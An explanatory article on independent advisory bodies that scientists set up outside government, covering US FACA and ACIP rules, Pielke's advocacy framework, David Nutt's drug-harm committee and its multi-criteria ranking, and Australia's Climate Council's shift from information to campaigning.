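# Rival advisory bodies founded by dismissed and resigning government experts

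## What official science advisers do and what a rival body lacks

An official advisory body is a committee that a government appoints to give it expert advice. It usually has a charter, a secretariat and a formal role in decisions such as setting an air quality standard or a vaccine schedule. A rival body is an independent group that does the same work, or checks it, without a government appointment. Since 2010, scientists in Britain, Australia and the United States have set up several such groups, often after ministers or agency heads dismissed them or closed their committees.

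In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA) sets the rules for official committees. In *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview for the US Congress, Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) count 1,021 committees in the 2023 fiscal year, 264 of them at the Department of Health and Human Services. FACA covers committees that the president or an agency sets up or controls and that have at least one member from outside the federal workforce. Each needs a charter, which the agency must refile every two years, and a membership "fairly balanced" in its points of view. Meetings normally require 15 days' public notice and are open unless a legal exemption applies, for example to protect trade secrets. A federal officer must approve the agenda and attend every meeting.

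Under FACA, the committee only advises, and federal officials decide. Some committees have real power because another law gives their advice legal effect.

### How a vaccine recommendation becomes insurance cover

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on vaccines. *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), from IDSA Reporter, the Infectious Diseases Society of America's news service, describes the usual procedure. Working groups review the studies and draft proposals. The full committee then reviews the evidence in public, weighs benefits and harms along with factors such as cost, feasibility and equity, and votes. The CDC director may adopt, change or reject the committee's recommendation.

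The Affordable Care Act requires most private insurers to cover a vaccine at no cost to the patient once the CDC director has adopted ACIP's recommendation and the vaccine is on the CDC's schedule for routine use, according to *ACIP, CDC, and Insurance Coverage of Vaccines in the United States*, a brief from the health policy research organisation KFF. Vaccines for Children, which supplies free vaccines to uninsured and some other eligible children, instead uses a list that ACIP itself draws up. Medicare Part B, part of the federal insurance scheme for older people, must cover four vaccines that Congress named in statute, whatever ACIP advises.

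Withdrawing an official recommendation can also end insurers' obligation to cover a vaccine. In May 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that the government no longer recommended Covid-19 vaccines for healthy pregnant women. KFF explained at the time that insurers would then no longer have to provide them free to that group.

### What a rival body loses and gains

A rival body can publish the same recommendation on the same evidence, but no insurer has to act on it, because the federal coverage rules refer to ACIP and the CDC. An insurer or a state may choose to follow another body, but must make a separate decision to do so. This lack of legal force matters most when the official committee stops working. In March 2026 a federal court blocked changes to ACIP's membership, and that autumn the committee still could not meet. Rochelle Walensky of Harvard Medical School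 told a conference that no vaccine policies were moving forward, including those on Vaccines for Children. The government has appealed, and the Commonwealth Fund's *New Federal Vaccine Recommendations Introduce Ambiguity* describes a final resolution as "likely years away".

Medical societies have published their own advice. Jason Goldman, immediate past president of the American College of Physicians, told the same conference that "we cannot replace a fully staffed, vetted, functioning, appropriately constituted ACIP", because the societies lack the resources. Medical societies brought the lawsuit over ACIP's new members, so they have some reason to stress how hard the committee is to replace, but the coverage rules support Goldman's claim.

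Governments also hold data that outsiders cannot see. The CDC's Vaccine Safety Datalink gives the agency access to the electronic records of more than 10 million people in 11 healthcare systems, according to a commentary from CIDRAP (2025), the University of Minnesota's infectious disease research centre. CDC staff can search those records for rare side effects and bring the results to ACIP before they are published. The Vaccine Integrity Project, a rival body at CIDRAP, worked from published studies, and CIDRAP's August 2025 slides, *From Data to Decisions*, list searches of three databases. Published studies can settle many questions about vaccines already in use, but they are a poor guide to a rare harm that has only begun to show up in patient records. Official advisers also have an informal advantage in their direct access to the government staff who work on the subject, according to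 *Science at the Table* (Barbati-Dajches, 2025).

Official advisers also have a secretariat. FACA makes the agency responsible for support services, including meeting space and help with public notices. Britain's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advises the government in a crisis, relies on civil servants to prepare papers for its members and turn their advice into briefs for ministers, according to the Institute for Government's *Scientific Advisory Group on Emergencies (SAGE)*. A rival body has to find volunteers, raise money or borrow staff, legal status or rooms from a host (an existing university, charity or society).

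The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US research and advocacy group, hosted an independent panel on air pollution during the first Trump administration. Its May 2025 guide, *Running an Independent Science Advisory Committee*, suggests recruiting someone who has served as the federal officer of an official committee. The guide also warns that members may have to write their own charge questions, the points on which an agency normally asks for advice.

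A government has no duty to reply to a rival body, but in the United States most official committees have no right to a reply under FACA either. The Act provides for a formal response only to presidential committees, which made up about 3% of the total in 2023. The president must tell Congress what action will follow from these committees' public recommendations, or why none will. Particular laws can go further. In England, regulations from 2009 require the health secretary to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the recommendations of the Joint Committee on Vaccination and Immunisation take effect. A group of equally qualified vaccine experts without that committee's legal status could not invoke the regulations.

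The members of a rival body, however, control their own agenda. They can meet at a day's notice on a question that no agency has asked. They can also publish at once, though the value of this depends on the country. FACA opens most US committee meetings to the public, whereas before May 2020 the British government withheld SAGE's minutes and attendance lists until an emergency was over. Members of a rival body can also say outright that a minister's policy is wrong, while US science committees generally leave policy alone unless a statute requires otherwise, as the Union of Concerned Scientists notes.

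The same freedom removes safeguards, because FACA's rules on balance and openness do not apply to a group that the government neither set up nor controls. UCS therefore urges founders to follow similar rules voluntarily, but readers would need to check whether each group does.

### Honest brokers and issue advocates

Scientists have long disputed how far they should use their authority to criticise policy, and much of the vocabulary comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of his book *The Honest Broker*, Pielke (2007) describes four roles that scientists can choose and complains that the "issue advocate" is crowding out the "honest broker". In a later online series under the same title, he defines an issue advocate as someone who tries to narrow a decision maker's choices, often to one, and an honest broker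 as someone who tries to clarify the choices or add to them. The other two roles are the pure scientist, who stays out of policy, and the science arbiter, who answers factual questions. A review of the book in American Scientist (2008) recounts his example of a visitor looking for somewhere to eat, in which the advocate steers the visitor to a favourite restaurant and the broker provides information on all of them.

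Pielke objects to "stealth" advocacy, in which experts present a political preference as a scientific finding. He does not object to open advocacy, which he calls fundamental to a healthy democracy.

The reviewer in American Scientist disputed the idea that more options are always better. Britain's Warnock report of 1984 narrowed the options by proposing a 14-day limit on research on human embryos, which gave politicians a boundary they could accept. The objection applies especially to advisory committees such as ACIP, which exists to make recommendations and so narrows choice by design. A rival body that takes over ACIP's work will do the same. It should keep its evidence reviews, which summarise what studies show, separate from its recommendations, which advise on what to do, because a group that presents a recommendation as a review is acting as a stealth advocate.

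Pielke thinks brokering is best done by authoritative committees with good connections to policy makers. A dismissed adviser has usually lost those connections. In ALLEA's 2022 interview *It Is Really Important for Experts to Know When They Are Helping*, he discussed "shadow" advice, his term for bodies that experts set up outside government to counter the official ones. He accepted that people in a democracy may organise this way, but warned that experts who do so can damage trust in expertise and government. In *Improve how science advice is provided to governments*, he gives Independent SAGE, a British group from the Covid-19 pandemic, as an example. He raises the harm to trust there as a possibility and does not claim to have measured it.

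### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Well-qualified experts can give sound advice and still see it ignored. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, explain this with three properties that an audience may or may not see in advice:

- salience: the advice is relevant to a decision the audience faces, and arrives in time for it;
- credibility: the advice meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy;
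- legitimacy: the process behind the advice was fair and took account of the audience's values and interests.

They argue that advice works only if it reaches a minimum level of all three with several audiences at once. The Global Biodiversity Assessment fell short on salience because its scientists pursued questions that held little interest for the governments it was meant to serve, and those governments largely ignored it. Attempts to improve one property can also harm another. Keeping politicians at a distance may make scientists look more credible but leave them answering questions that don't interest anyone in office.

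This account is best treated as a list of things to look for. Its evidence comes from case studies of water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries, none of which involved ousted advisers. The journal version, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), makes the more cautious claim that such efforts are "more likely to be effective" when they strengthen all three properties. *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World* (Cash and Belloy, 2020) re-examined the model for a "post-truth world" and tentatively found it still useful.

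Former official advisers are likely to be strong on scientific quality, so a rival body is more likely to be weak in salience and legitimacy. An official committee gets much of its salience from the agency, which asks it a question when a decision is due. A rival body has to guess both the question and the date. Its legitimacy is also open to challenge, because its members chose themselves or a host chose them. That weakness is smaller if the audience thinks the government has packed the official committee.

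### Four origins

A group's claim to legitimacy depends partly on how it began. Rival bodies have four origins, and some have more than one.

- The government abolished the official body and former members carried on. Australia's Climate Council succeeded a commission that a new government closed in 2013.
- The government dismissed the members. Scientists whom the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) dismissed from an air pollution panel in 2018 met again a year later with help from UCS.
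- Members resigned. In Britain several drug advisers left their official council after the home secretary dismissed its chair, David Nutt, in 2009, and some of them joined the independent committee that Nutt founded.
- Outsiders set up a parallel group while the official body was still at work.

Two of the best-known rival bodies were formed while the official committees were still sitting, rather than by ousted experts regrouping. David King, a former government chief scientific adviser, convened Independent SAGE in 2020. In an interview carried by the Pulitzer Center, he complained that the government kept SAGE's membership and advice secret. The founders of the Vaccine Integrity Project were preparing for trouble they expected. The project began on 24 April 2025, the date of ContagionLive's *CIDRAP Launches its Vaccine Integrity Project* (2025). CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK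 Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* recounts Kennedy's dismissal of all 17 ACIP members that June. By 6 June, CIDRAP (2025) had reported finishing a first round of discussions on what independent bodies might do apart from government.

Former members of an official committee know its unfinished work and can claim to be continuing it, while outsiders have to establish their standing from nothing. Outsiders may also face an official committee that still has its legal role and the data.

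### How to judge a rival body

A rival body can succeed or fail separately in credibility, influence and durability. A group might survive for years on donations from people who already agree with it and never change a decision, while a panel that meets only once might write the report a court relies on.

Credibility here means an audience's belief that the body is competent and honest. Doctors may trust a group that much of the public regards as partisan, so evidence of credibility has to specify the audience. Surveys and experiments provide the most direct evidence. Cash and colleagues observe that people who cannot check the science themselves judge it by the process, participants and organisations involved. A professional society's endorsement is therefore some evidence of credibility among doctors. The qualifications of the rival body's members are evidence of its competence, but they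 do not show that anyone believes it.

Influence means a traceable effect on a decision, such as a standard, law, clinical guideline or court ruling. The best evidence is a document in which the decision maker cites or adopts the advice. Press coverage and downloads do not count, and agreement alone is weak evidence, since an agency may have reached the same view unaided. The Union of Concerned Scientists recommends submitting advice to the agency's docket, the public file on a proposed rule, so that courts can consult it later. Submission alone does not show that the advice affected the decision.

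Durability means the group keeps doing the work after the dispute that produced it has faded from the news. The evidence for this is dated reports, regular meetings, paid staff and renewed funding, not just a website that is still online. A group that closes because it runs out of money has failed to last, but one that disbands because a new government has restored the official committee may have finished its job.

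## The Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, 2010 onwards

In October 2009 Britain's home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed David Nutt as chair of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), the official advisory body on illegal drugs. Nutt, a psychopharmacologist at Imperial College London, had publicly criticised ministers' decisions on cannabis and ecstasy, and Johnson wrote to him that he could not have "public confusion between scientific advice and policy", according to Times Higher Education's *Nutt sacked by Home Secretary*.

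Nutt launched the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs on 15 January 2010. Corbyn (2010) reported in *Nutt unveils independent alternative on drugs* that it had 14 members, including four of the five people who had resigned from the council in protest at his dismissal. Nutt said he hoped that the council would use the committee's advice and that the government would even commission work from it. Toby Jackson, a hedge fund manager, provided the founding money. The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, which had published the lecture that led to Nutt's dismissal, hosted the committee.

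Relations with the official council were friendly at first. Its interim chair, Les Iversen, sent Nutt a supportive email. Nutt told Laursen, in *Sacked drugs advisor launches private panel*, that five sitting members were interested in serving on both bodies, and the Home Office confirmed that they could. But the neuroscientist Colin Blakemore, who had written an earlier ranking of drug harms with Nutt, warned that if the two bodies read the evidence differently, the disagreement could damage the council and weaken its advice. The Home Office told Corbyn (2010), in *New drugs panel could undermine ACMD's position*, that it had no plans to change what the council did.

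The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, which hosted the committee, denied that it was a rival. The Centre's *Warning* described a body that would deal only with the science, whereas Iversen had said that only a few of the council's members were scientists. Nutt took a similar position that spring in an interview with Sare (2010), in *David and Goliath*. By then the committee had 26 members, all scientists, and he told readers not to expect policy statements. It had started work on ketamine, "smart drugs", decisions about risk and a better way to assess harm. Nutt said its main audience was the public, and argued that the council could never be fully independent while it was part of a government department.

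### How the 2010 ranking works

The work on assessing harm led to the committee's best-known publication, *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010), which appeared in The Lancet that November and ranked 20 drugs. Les King was a chemist who had resigned from the council, and Lawrence Phillips, of the London School of Economics, specialised in multi-criteria decision analysis, a way of comparing options that differ in many respects. For Nutt's earlier ranking, from 2007, experts had given only scores. Under the new method, they also judged how much each kind of harm mattered. *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* presents this change as an effort to make the scale more valid.

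Members of the committee and two invited specialists did the scoring in a one-day workshop. The method has four steps.

1. The group agrees on the criteria. Here there were 16. Nine cover harm to the user, such as death from a single dose, death from longer-term effects such as lung cancer, dependence, and the loss of a job or a relationship. Seven cover harm to others, among them injury, crime, family breakdown and economic cost.
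2. The group scores each drug on each criterion. The most harmful drug on a criterion gets 100 and a drug that does no harm gets 0. The rest fall in between in proportion, so a drug with 50 does half as much harm of that kind as the worst one.
3. The group weights the criteria. A score of 100 for environmental damage may matter far less than a score of 100 for deaths. In "swing weighting", participants compare the swing from 0 to 100 on one criterion with the same swing on another, and judge how much each matters. They then scale the weights so that they add up to 100%.
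4. For each drug, the analyst multiplies every score by the weight of its criterion and adds up the results.

Alcohol came first with 72 points out of 100, followed by heroin with 55 and crack cocaine with 54. Tobacco scored 26.

The weights are judgements, and a different set can produce a different order. Nutt and his co-authors put 46% of the total weight on harm to users and 54% on harm to others. Alcohol's 72 points consist of 26 for harm to users and 46 for harm to others. For heroin the two parts are 34 and 21, and for crack they are 37 and 17. Dividing each part by its weight gives a score out of 100 for each kind of harm, so alcohol's harm to others is 46 ÷ 0.54, or about 85. If *w* is the weight on harm to users, then:

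overall score = *w* × harm to users + (1 − *w*) × harm to others

The last column below shows what happens if *w* rises from 46% to 75% and the weights within each group keep their proportions.

| Drug | Harm to users | Harm to others | Overall, *w* = 46% | Overall, *w* = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 57 | 85 | 72 | 64 |
| Heroin | 74 | 39 | 55 | 65 |
| Crack cocaine | 80 | 31 | 54 | 68 |

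The order reverses, although the facts about the drugs have not changed. Alcohol's first place is still fairly secure, because crack overtakes it only when the weight on harm to users reaches about 69%. A much smaller change in that weight puts crack above heroin.

### Can one score guide the law?

The following year, three American researchers attacked the whole exercise in *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness* (Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson, 2011). They claimed that even a perfect ranking of harms could not settle a drug's "scheduling", the decision to ban it or restrict it to medical use.

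They also had technical objections to the 2010 scores. They thought the panel had judged harm to users per person but harm to others mostly for society as a whole, and had then added the two. Tobacco and GHB, a sedative, each scored 37 for harm to users. Overall, tobacco scored 26 and GHB 19, although Britain had about 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users. The critics wrote that few people would believe tobacco does only a third more harm to society than GHB. Phillips later described the method differently, telling participants in an American version that earlier panels had considered the number of users as well as the harm to each. The published figures fit the critics' reading better, since a panel that counted users could hardly have given tobacco and GHB the same score for harm to users.

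Adding up the criteria also assumes that each kind of harm counts for the same amount whatever the others are, but dependence matters only when the substance also does harm. A harmless substance that people could not give up would be of no more concern than water, and a deadly one that nobody wanted to take would be no more of a drug problem than arsenic.

The critics' main argument was that governments choose whether to ban cocaine, not whether to have cocaine or amphetamine, so policy should depend on how much a change in the law would change the harm. Some of the harm in the ranking, such as drug-related crime and the cost of prisons, comes partly from the law itself. Someone can therefore accept that alcohol does the most harm and still oppose prohibition, which would create harms of its own. Banning every drug above a cut-off score can also give absurd results. Powder cocaine scored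 27 and crack 54, so any cut-off between them would ban crack but allow the powder, which people can easily turn into crack.

Caulkins and colleagues proposed replacing the single score with a table that had a column for each kind of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one for the harms under the present law and one for those expected under a different law. Politicians would decide how much weight to give each harm. The critics thought this decision belonged to politicians because scientists have no special authority over how much a death matters compared with an addiction.

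The journal Addiction published their article with replies from Nutt and others, and Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011) summarises the exchange. Nutt defended the 2007 ranking as imperfect but "good enough to be useful". He argued that politicians are used to such estimates, because every decision on a drug's legal class already reduces its harms to one point on a scale. Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall, two Canadian researchers, thought the urgent problem was that governments ignored the evidence, and expected them to ignore more complicated rankings too. The critics replied that if the public struggles with several scales at once, that is an obstacle to overcome and no reason to accept a bad measure.

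Both sides are right about different uses of the ranking. British law puts illegal drugs in three classes, A to C, with the heaviest penalties for Class A. A ranking can show that this order does not match expert views of harm, but a minister cannot use it to judge whether moving a drug to another class would reduce harm. For that, the minister would need something like the critics' second row.

### Rankings in other countries

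Researchers have since repeated the exercise in several places, with mostly similar results. Van Amsterdam, Nutt and colleagues brought together 40 experts from 21 EU countries for *European rating of drug harms*. Alcohol again scored 72 and heroin 55, while crack scored 50. In a workshop for *The Australian drug harms ranking study* (2019), 25 experts scored 22 drugs. A New Zealand team followed in 2023, adding criteria for spiritual damage and for harm passed between generations. Alcohol came first in both countries.

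Broman and colleagues (2026) report a different ranking for the United States. At a two-day meeting in July 2024, 17 experts scored 19 drugs on 18 criteria, including two new ones for withdrawal and legal consequences. Fentanyl came first with 90, followed by methamphetamine (84), crack (83), heroin (82) and alcohol (73). For the drugs that both studies covered, the American and British scores still had a correlation of 0.87, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The American scores had little relationship to the country's official drug schedules, with a correlation of −0.26.

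This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the panels were not independent. Phillips ran the American meeting for a fee, analysed the scores and wrote the first draft of the results. In *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT*, Näslund, Ott and colleagues (2026) counted five earlier expert rankings, from Nutt's of 2007 to New Zealand's, and found that one senior author had taken part in all of them. They think this probably helped make the results consistent.

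Studies that used other methods give some independent support. *Ranking the Harm of Psychoactive Drugs Including Prescription Analgesics*, a German study, used questionnaires sent to addiction doctors instead of a workshop. The doctors, 101 in the first round and 36 in the second, put alcohol among the most harmful drugs, alongside heroin, cocaine and methamphetamine. In the study by Näslund and colleagues, 110 Swedish medical students ranked alcohol first among seven types of drug for harm to society, but put heroin, crack and fentanyl highest for harm to the user. The claim that alcohol does a great deal of harm to other people therefore does not depend on Nutt's method, although alcohol's exact place in an overall ranking depends on both the method and the country.

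### From mephedrone to medical cannabis

Within weeks of its launch, the committee faced its first test in British politics over mephedrone, a stimulant that was then legal. Use of the drug was spreading quickly, and newspapers had linked it to several deaths. When head teachers called for a ban, Nutt said that rushing to classify the drug would be premature, that some of the reported deaths had been false alarms, and that criminal convictions could harm users more than the drug did. He said in the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Statement by Professor David Nutt on calls to ban mephedrone* that the committee would discuss the matter on 23 April.

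The government's ban on mephedrone took effect on 16 April, a week before the committee's meeting. *Mephedrone* (Sare, 2010) describes ministers pressing the official council for advice in time to pass the ban before Parliament broke up for an election. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, ministers had to consult the council before making such a ban, but they did not have to wait for the committee. Eric Carlin, a council member, resigned over the rushed decision, and Nutt told The Independent that the council's discussion had been "a travesty". Blakemore's fear of open disagreement had come true within three months, though no one measured whether the disagreement weakened the council's advice.

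In March 2010 the government published principles for its treatment of scientific advice, which it had drawn up in response to Nutt's dismissal and the resignations that followed. The new committee had little to do with them, since ministers had begun consulting on a draft a month before the committee's launch. Polly Taylor, a specialist in veterinary anaesthesia, resigned from the council over the principles, according to Chemistry World's *Rules for treatment of scientific advice in UK government unsatisfactory*.

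The 2010 ranking did not lead to a general revision of the drug classes. Ecstasy, LSD and magic mushrooms, which scored near the bottom, are still in Class A. Stevens and Measham, who observed British drug policy from inside the civil service and the council respectively, describe it as a ratchet. They cite a rule of thumb from the psychologist Robert MacCoun that research can help make a drug law tougher but never more lenient. If they are right, a rival body that mostly argues for leniency starts at a disadvantage however good its science is.

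The change in the law on medical cannabis in 2018 seems to break the rule, and it went the way that Nutt and his colleagues wanted. Cannabis had been in Schedule 1 of the drug regulations, the category for drugs with little or no medical value. (The schedules control medical use and are separate from the classes, which set criminal penalties.) In June 2018, after public campaigns by the families of sick children, the home secretary, Sajid Javid, ordered a review. The documents then show each step of the decision:

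- The chief medical officer for England, Sally Davies, summarised recent reviews of the evidence. Davies (2018), in *Cannabis Scheduling Review Part 1*, concluded that some cannabis medicines worked for certain conditions and that they should leave Schedule 1.
- The official council then had three weeks to advise on the schedule. It did not reassess the medical evidence. It recommended Schedule 2, which allows doctors to prescribe a drug under strict controls, once the government had defined the products, as Home Office (2018) reported.
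- The government made the change in November 2018.

No step in this sequence depended on Nutt's committee. By then it had become a charity called Drug Science, whose own *About T21* says that the change came "after advocacy from patient groups". The 2010 ranking compared the harms of drug use, whereas the 2018 decision depended on whether cannabis products had medical benefits, and cannabis for any other purpose stayed in Class B. Years of public argument by Nutt and his colleagues may have made the change easier for ministers to accept, but this is a guess. Judging by the documents, the decision agreed with the committee's views, but the influence came from the families, the chief medical officer and the council.

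### Drug Science and its patient registry

The charity had more to do under the new law than under the old one. Doctors could now prescribe cannabis, but few patients could get it from the National Health Service. James, Robertshaw and colleagues (2021) described access as still "challenging" in *Online survey into developing a model for a legal cannabis market*, published in the charity's journal, Drug Science, Policy and Law. Private clinics met most of the demand. Pharmacies dispensed 346,600 cannabis products in the year to March 2024, more than double the number a year earlier and almost all on private prescription, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Medical cannabis not effective as a mental health treatment, finds meta analysis* (2026).

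Drug Science had set up a registry, Project Twenty21, to follow such patients. It ran from 2020 to the end of 2024. Cannabis companies were among its funders. Patients could buy products at a discount, and in return the charity collected data on their symptoms and quality of life. More than 4,000 people got medical cannabis through it, according to Drug Science's *Medical Cannabis Working Group*. The charity says it will use the results to argue for NHS funding.

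In 2010 the committee's chair told readers not to expect policy statements, but in May 2025 Drug Science published a post that supported the London Drugs Commission's report on cannabis and described the current prohibition as a failure. Its chief medical officer, Mike Barnes, also chairs the Cannabis Industry Council. In Pielke's terms, the charity has become a fairly open issue advocate. Nutt is still its chief scientific officer, and it still describes its work as free from political or commercial influence.

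In 2026 the charity disputed a meta-analysis in a leading journal, The Lancet Psychiatry. The study, which pooled the results of earlier trials, found little or no evidence that cannabis medicines help with most mental illnesses. This mattered to the charity because 42% of the patients in its registry gave a psychiatric condition as their main reason for treatment. In *Metanalytical Madness Over Medical Cannabis*, Nutt, Lynskey and colleagues replied that many of the anxiety trials had tested only a single dose, although even fast-acting anxiety drugs can take weeks to reach their full effect. They also objected that the study grouped together THC and cannabidiol, two components of cannabis with very different effects. The journal corrected an error they had found in a table but declined to publish their commentary, which they put on the charity's website.

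They propose instead giving more weight to patients' experience in ordinary treatment. More than 90% of the registry's patients had another illness, which would have kept them out of a typical trial. In a July editorial, Lynskey, Phillips and colleagues (2026) compared 176 registry patients who had generalised anxiety disorder with four trials covering 292 people. The registry patients improved substantially within three months, while the trials had found little benefit. Lynskey and colleagues attribute most of the gap to flaws in the trials.

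The complaint about single doses is a good one, but the registry cannot supply the missing evidence because it had no comparison group. People often seek a new treatment when their symptoms are worst, and many would have felt better three months later without it. Patients who have chosen and paid for a treatment may also expect it to work, and those it does not help are more likely to stop reporting. A randomised trial that lasted several weeks and admitted patients with other illnesses would answer the charity's objections, but Nutt and his co-authors argue that companies have little reason to pay for one because they can hardly protect a plant product from competitors.

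## Australia's Climate Council, 2013 onwards

Australia's Climate Council, like Nutt's committee, first promised to keep out of policy and later campaigned. It replaced the Climate Commission, which Julia Gillard's Labor government had set up in February 2011 to explain climate change to the public.

### What the Climate Commission was for

Greg Combet, the minister for climate change, presented the Commission as an authoritative and independent source of information for all Australians. He also said it would "help build the consensus required to move to a clean energy future", according to Sustainability Matters' *Launch of the climate commission* (2011). These aims were hard to combine. Under the terms of reference, later quoted by the news site Crikey, the commissioners could not comment on policy but had to explain the purpose and operation of a carbon price, which became one of the most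 divisive issues in Australian politics.

Tim Flannery, a scientist and popular author, led the six commissioners. The others included Will Steffen, a climate scientist, Lesley Hughes, a biologist, and Gerry Hueston, a former president of BP in Australasia. The Fifth Estate's *Tim Flannery* gives the budget as A$5.6 million over four years, although later news reports put it at A$5 million or A$5.4 million. The budget for the first financial year was A$781,000, including A$240,000 for the commissioners and a panel of scientific advisers, according to the Senate Standing Committee on Environment and Communications' *Answers to questions on notice* (2011). The climate change department ran the secretariat and approved the spending.

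The Commission was an unusual official body because its main audience was the public. The Conversation's *Government doesn't need climate bodies, it needs commitment* pointed out that the government had not set up the Commission as its source of scientific advice, so closing it would not directly affect the quality of that advice. An outside group could therefore take over nearly all of the Commission's work, which is not true of a committee such as ACIP.

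### Why the government closed it

Tony Abbott's Liberal-National coalition took office on 18 September 2013. The next day the new environment minister, Greg Hunt, phoned Flannery to tell him the Commission was finished, as SBS News' *Abbott abolishes Climate Commission* reported. Wilkinson's *When the climate sceptics arrived* (2020) dates the call to the 18th, but the SBS report is better evidence because it was written at the time. Flannery told Wilkinson the conversation was short and courteous. Hunt dismissed other commissioners by letter.

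Hunt's stated reasons were efficiency and cost. In a statement quoted in Eco-Business' *Abbott shuts down Climate Commission*, he said the environment department would continue the Commission's work, avoiding duplication. The closure would save A$580,000 that financial year and up to A$1.6 million a year afterwards.

The Commission duplicated some of the work of the Bureau of Meteorology and the national research agency, CSIRO, which already published climate science. But the savings were tiny relative to the national budget, and Andrew Bradley of the European Climate Foundation called the closure "a symbolic gesture" in an interview for Yeo's *Australia Climate Commission starts fightback against Abbott cuts*. Abbott told Wilkinson that he thought the case for drastic cuts in carbon dioxide was not well founded. The government also took down the Commission's website, which teachers and others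 had been using. Cost is a poor explanation for that, because the government had already paid for the material.

### From a phone call to a million dollars

Crikey reported that the University of Melbourne had considered taking in the Commission before the closure, because people had known for some time that the coalition meant to abolish it. Flannery and his colleagues set up an independent charity instead, and launched it in five days.

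- **Thursday 19 September:** Hunt phoned Flannery.
- **Sunday 22 September:** Cameron Neil, a supporter in Melbourne, started an online petition for a publicly funded climate authority. It had nearly 4,000 signatures by Tuesday morning, according to Carter (2013), in *Climate Commission to live on as privately funded body*.
- **Tuesday 24 September:** The council's website opened at midnight. The first donation was A$15, and the first hour brought in A$1,000. By the time of the public launch that morning, more than 1,000 people had given about A$35,000, as Pro Bono Australia's *Flannery Leads Not for Profit Climate Council* (2013) reported.
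- **Wednesday 25 September:** At 9am, 33 hours after the website opened, the total stood at A$420,000 from 8,500 donors.
- **Friday 27 September:** The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, published a major report. Flannery said that 20,000 people had now contributed and that he expected the total to approach A$1 million within a day, according to Pro Bono Australia's *Climate Council Set to Reach $1M in Donations* (2013). The council promised a plain-language summary of the IPCC report for the following Monday.

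The council now says it raised A$1.1 million from more than 16,000 people in ten days, which is more money but fewer donors than in the early reports. SBS News' *Climate Council nets $1m in donations* gave an average donation of A$50, which is consistent with A$1 million from 20,000 people. The later figures imply an average of about A$69. Flannery (2014) was still thanking 20,000 donors a year later.

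The early count may have included repeat gifts, or people who had signed up without paying. The first day's figures hint at this, since Junkee's *Meet The Climate Council* reported over 10,000 people signing up as founding members, while Crikey reported 8,500 donors for about the same sum. The lower total is safer to use because the Climate Council's *Annual Report 2014* (2014) also gives "more than 16,000" donors for the whole financial year to June 2014. The same report dates the launch to 23 September, probably because the website opened at midnight between the two days.

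Either way, the appeal far exceeded the previous Australian crowdfunding record, which SBS News gave as A$243,480 for a video game.

Hunt welcomed the new body and used its success to defend the closure, telling Carter that taxpayers had never needed to fund work that people would pay for privately. The council spent only A$912,417 in its first financial year, partly because the councillors worked unpaid for six months and supporters provided free services worth A$216,000. Few abolished committees could expect the same support. The Commission had a famous leader, its subject had just dominated an election, and its closure made headlines.

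### From information to campaigning

On launch day Flannery said the council existed for "one reason alone", to give the public reliable and easily understood information. Steffen told Chemistry World that one of the first things the former commissioners agreed on was to keep the Commission's rule against commenting on policy.

The council's annual reports show how it moved away from that rule.

- **2013–14:** The council described its purpose as providing authoritative information, and printed a supporter's praise for choosing communication over advocacy. Yet its June 2014 report on electricity already made a case for replacing old coal-fired power stations with renewable energy.
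- **2016–17:** It still called itself a provider of information, but the Climate Council's *Annual Report 2016-17* (2017) sets out a method for changing public opinion, which was to repeat the same message as often and as widely as possible. The council also took credit for supplying facts to other groups' campaigns against the Carmichael coal mine in Queensland.
- **2018–19:** In the Climate Council's *Annual Report 2018-19* (2020), it was both a "climate science communications organisation" and "courageous in demanding climate action".
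- **2019–20:** The Climate Council's *Annual Report 2020* gives its mission as "to catalyse climate action".
- **2021–22:** Two of the three priorities in the Climate Council's *Annual Report 2022* were "Growing the good" and "Stopping the bad".

By 2024 the Climate Council wrote on its website that it "exists to accelerate cuts to climate pollution, fast". Its stated mission therefore changed around 2019–20, the year of the Black Summer bushfires, but by then it had been trying to change public opinion for at least three years.

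The council went further in the 2025 federal election, spending a year campaigning against the conservative opposition's plan to build nuclear power stations. It also ran two national television advertisements aimed at persuadable voters in key electorates. In one, Greg Mullins, a former fire commissioner for New South Wales, warned of another Black Summer and told viewers to "vote like our lives depend on it". The council's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) lists making nuclear energy "politically toxic at the ballot box" among the year's achievements.

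### Was campaigning a proper use of expertise?

Mullins's experience supports the change. Before the Black Summer fires, he and other former emergency chiefs tried to warn the prime minister, Scott Morrison, of the danger. Thom (2023) reports that Mullins told a panel the government was not interested, because admitting the problem would have meant admitting that it had to do more about climate change. More information would not have helped, because the government did not want it. Mullins credits persistent public advocacy with eventually changing opinion.

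Many of the councillors know about solutions as well as science. Hueston came from the oil industry, and Greg Bourne is a former chair of the Australian Renewable Energy Agency. People with that background are within their expertise when they say a power station would be slow or expensive to build. Before the opposition published the costs of its nuclear plan, the council sent 180 journalists a list of seven flaws it expected to find in the modelling. The council says the modelling contained all seven.

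The Commission had not been wholly neutral either. Its orders to explain the carbon price and help build consensus for clean energy already put it close to politics. The council is at least open about what it wants, whereas Pielke objects to advocates who hide their preferences behind the science.

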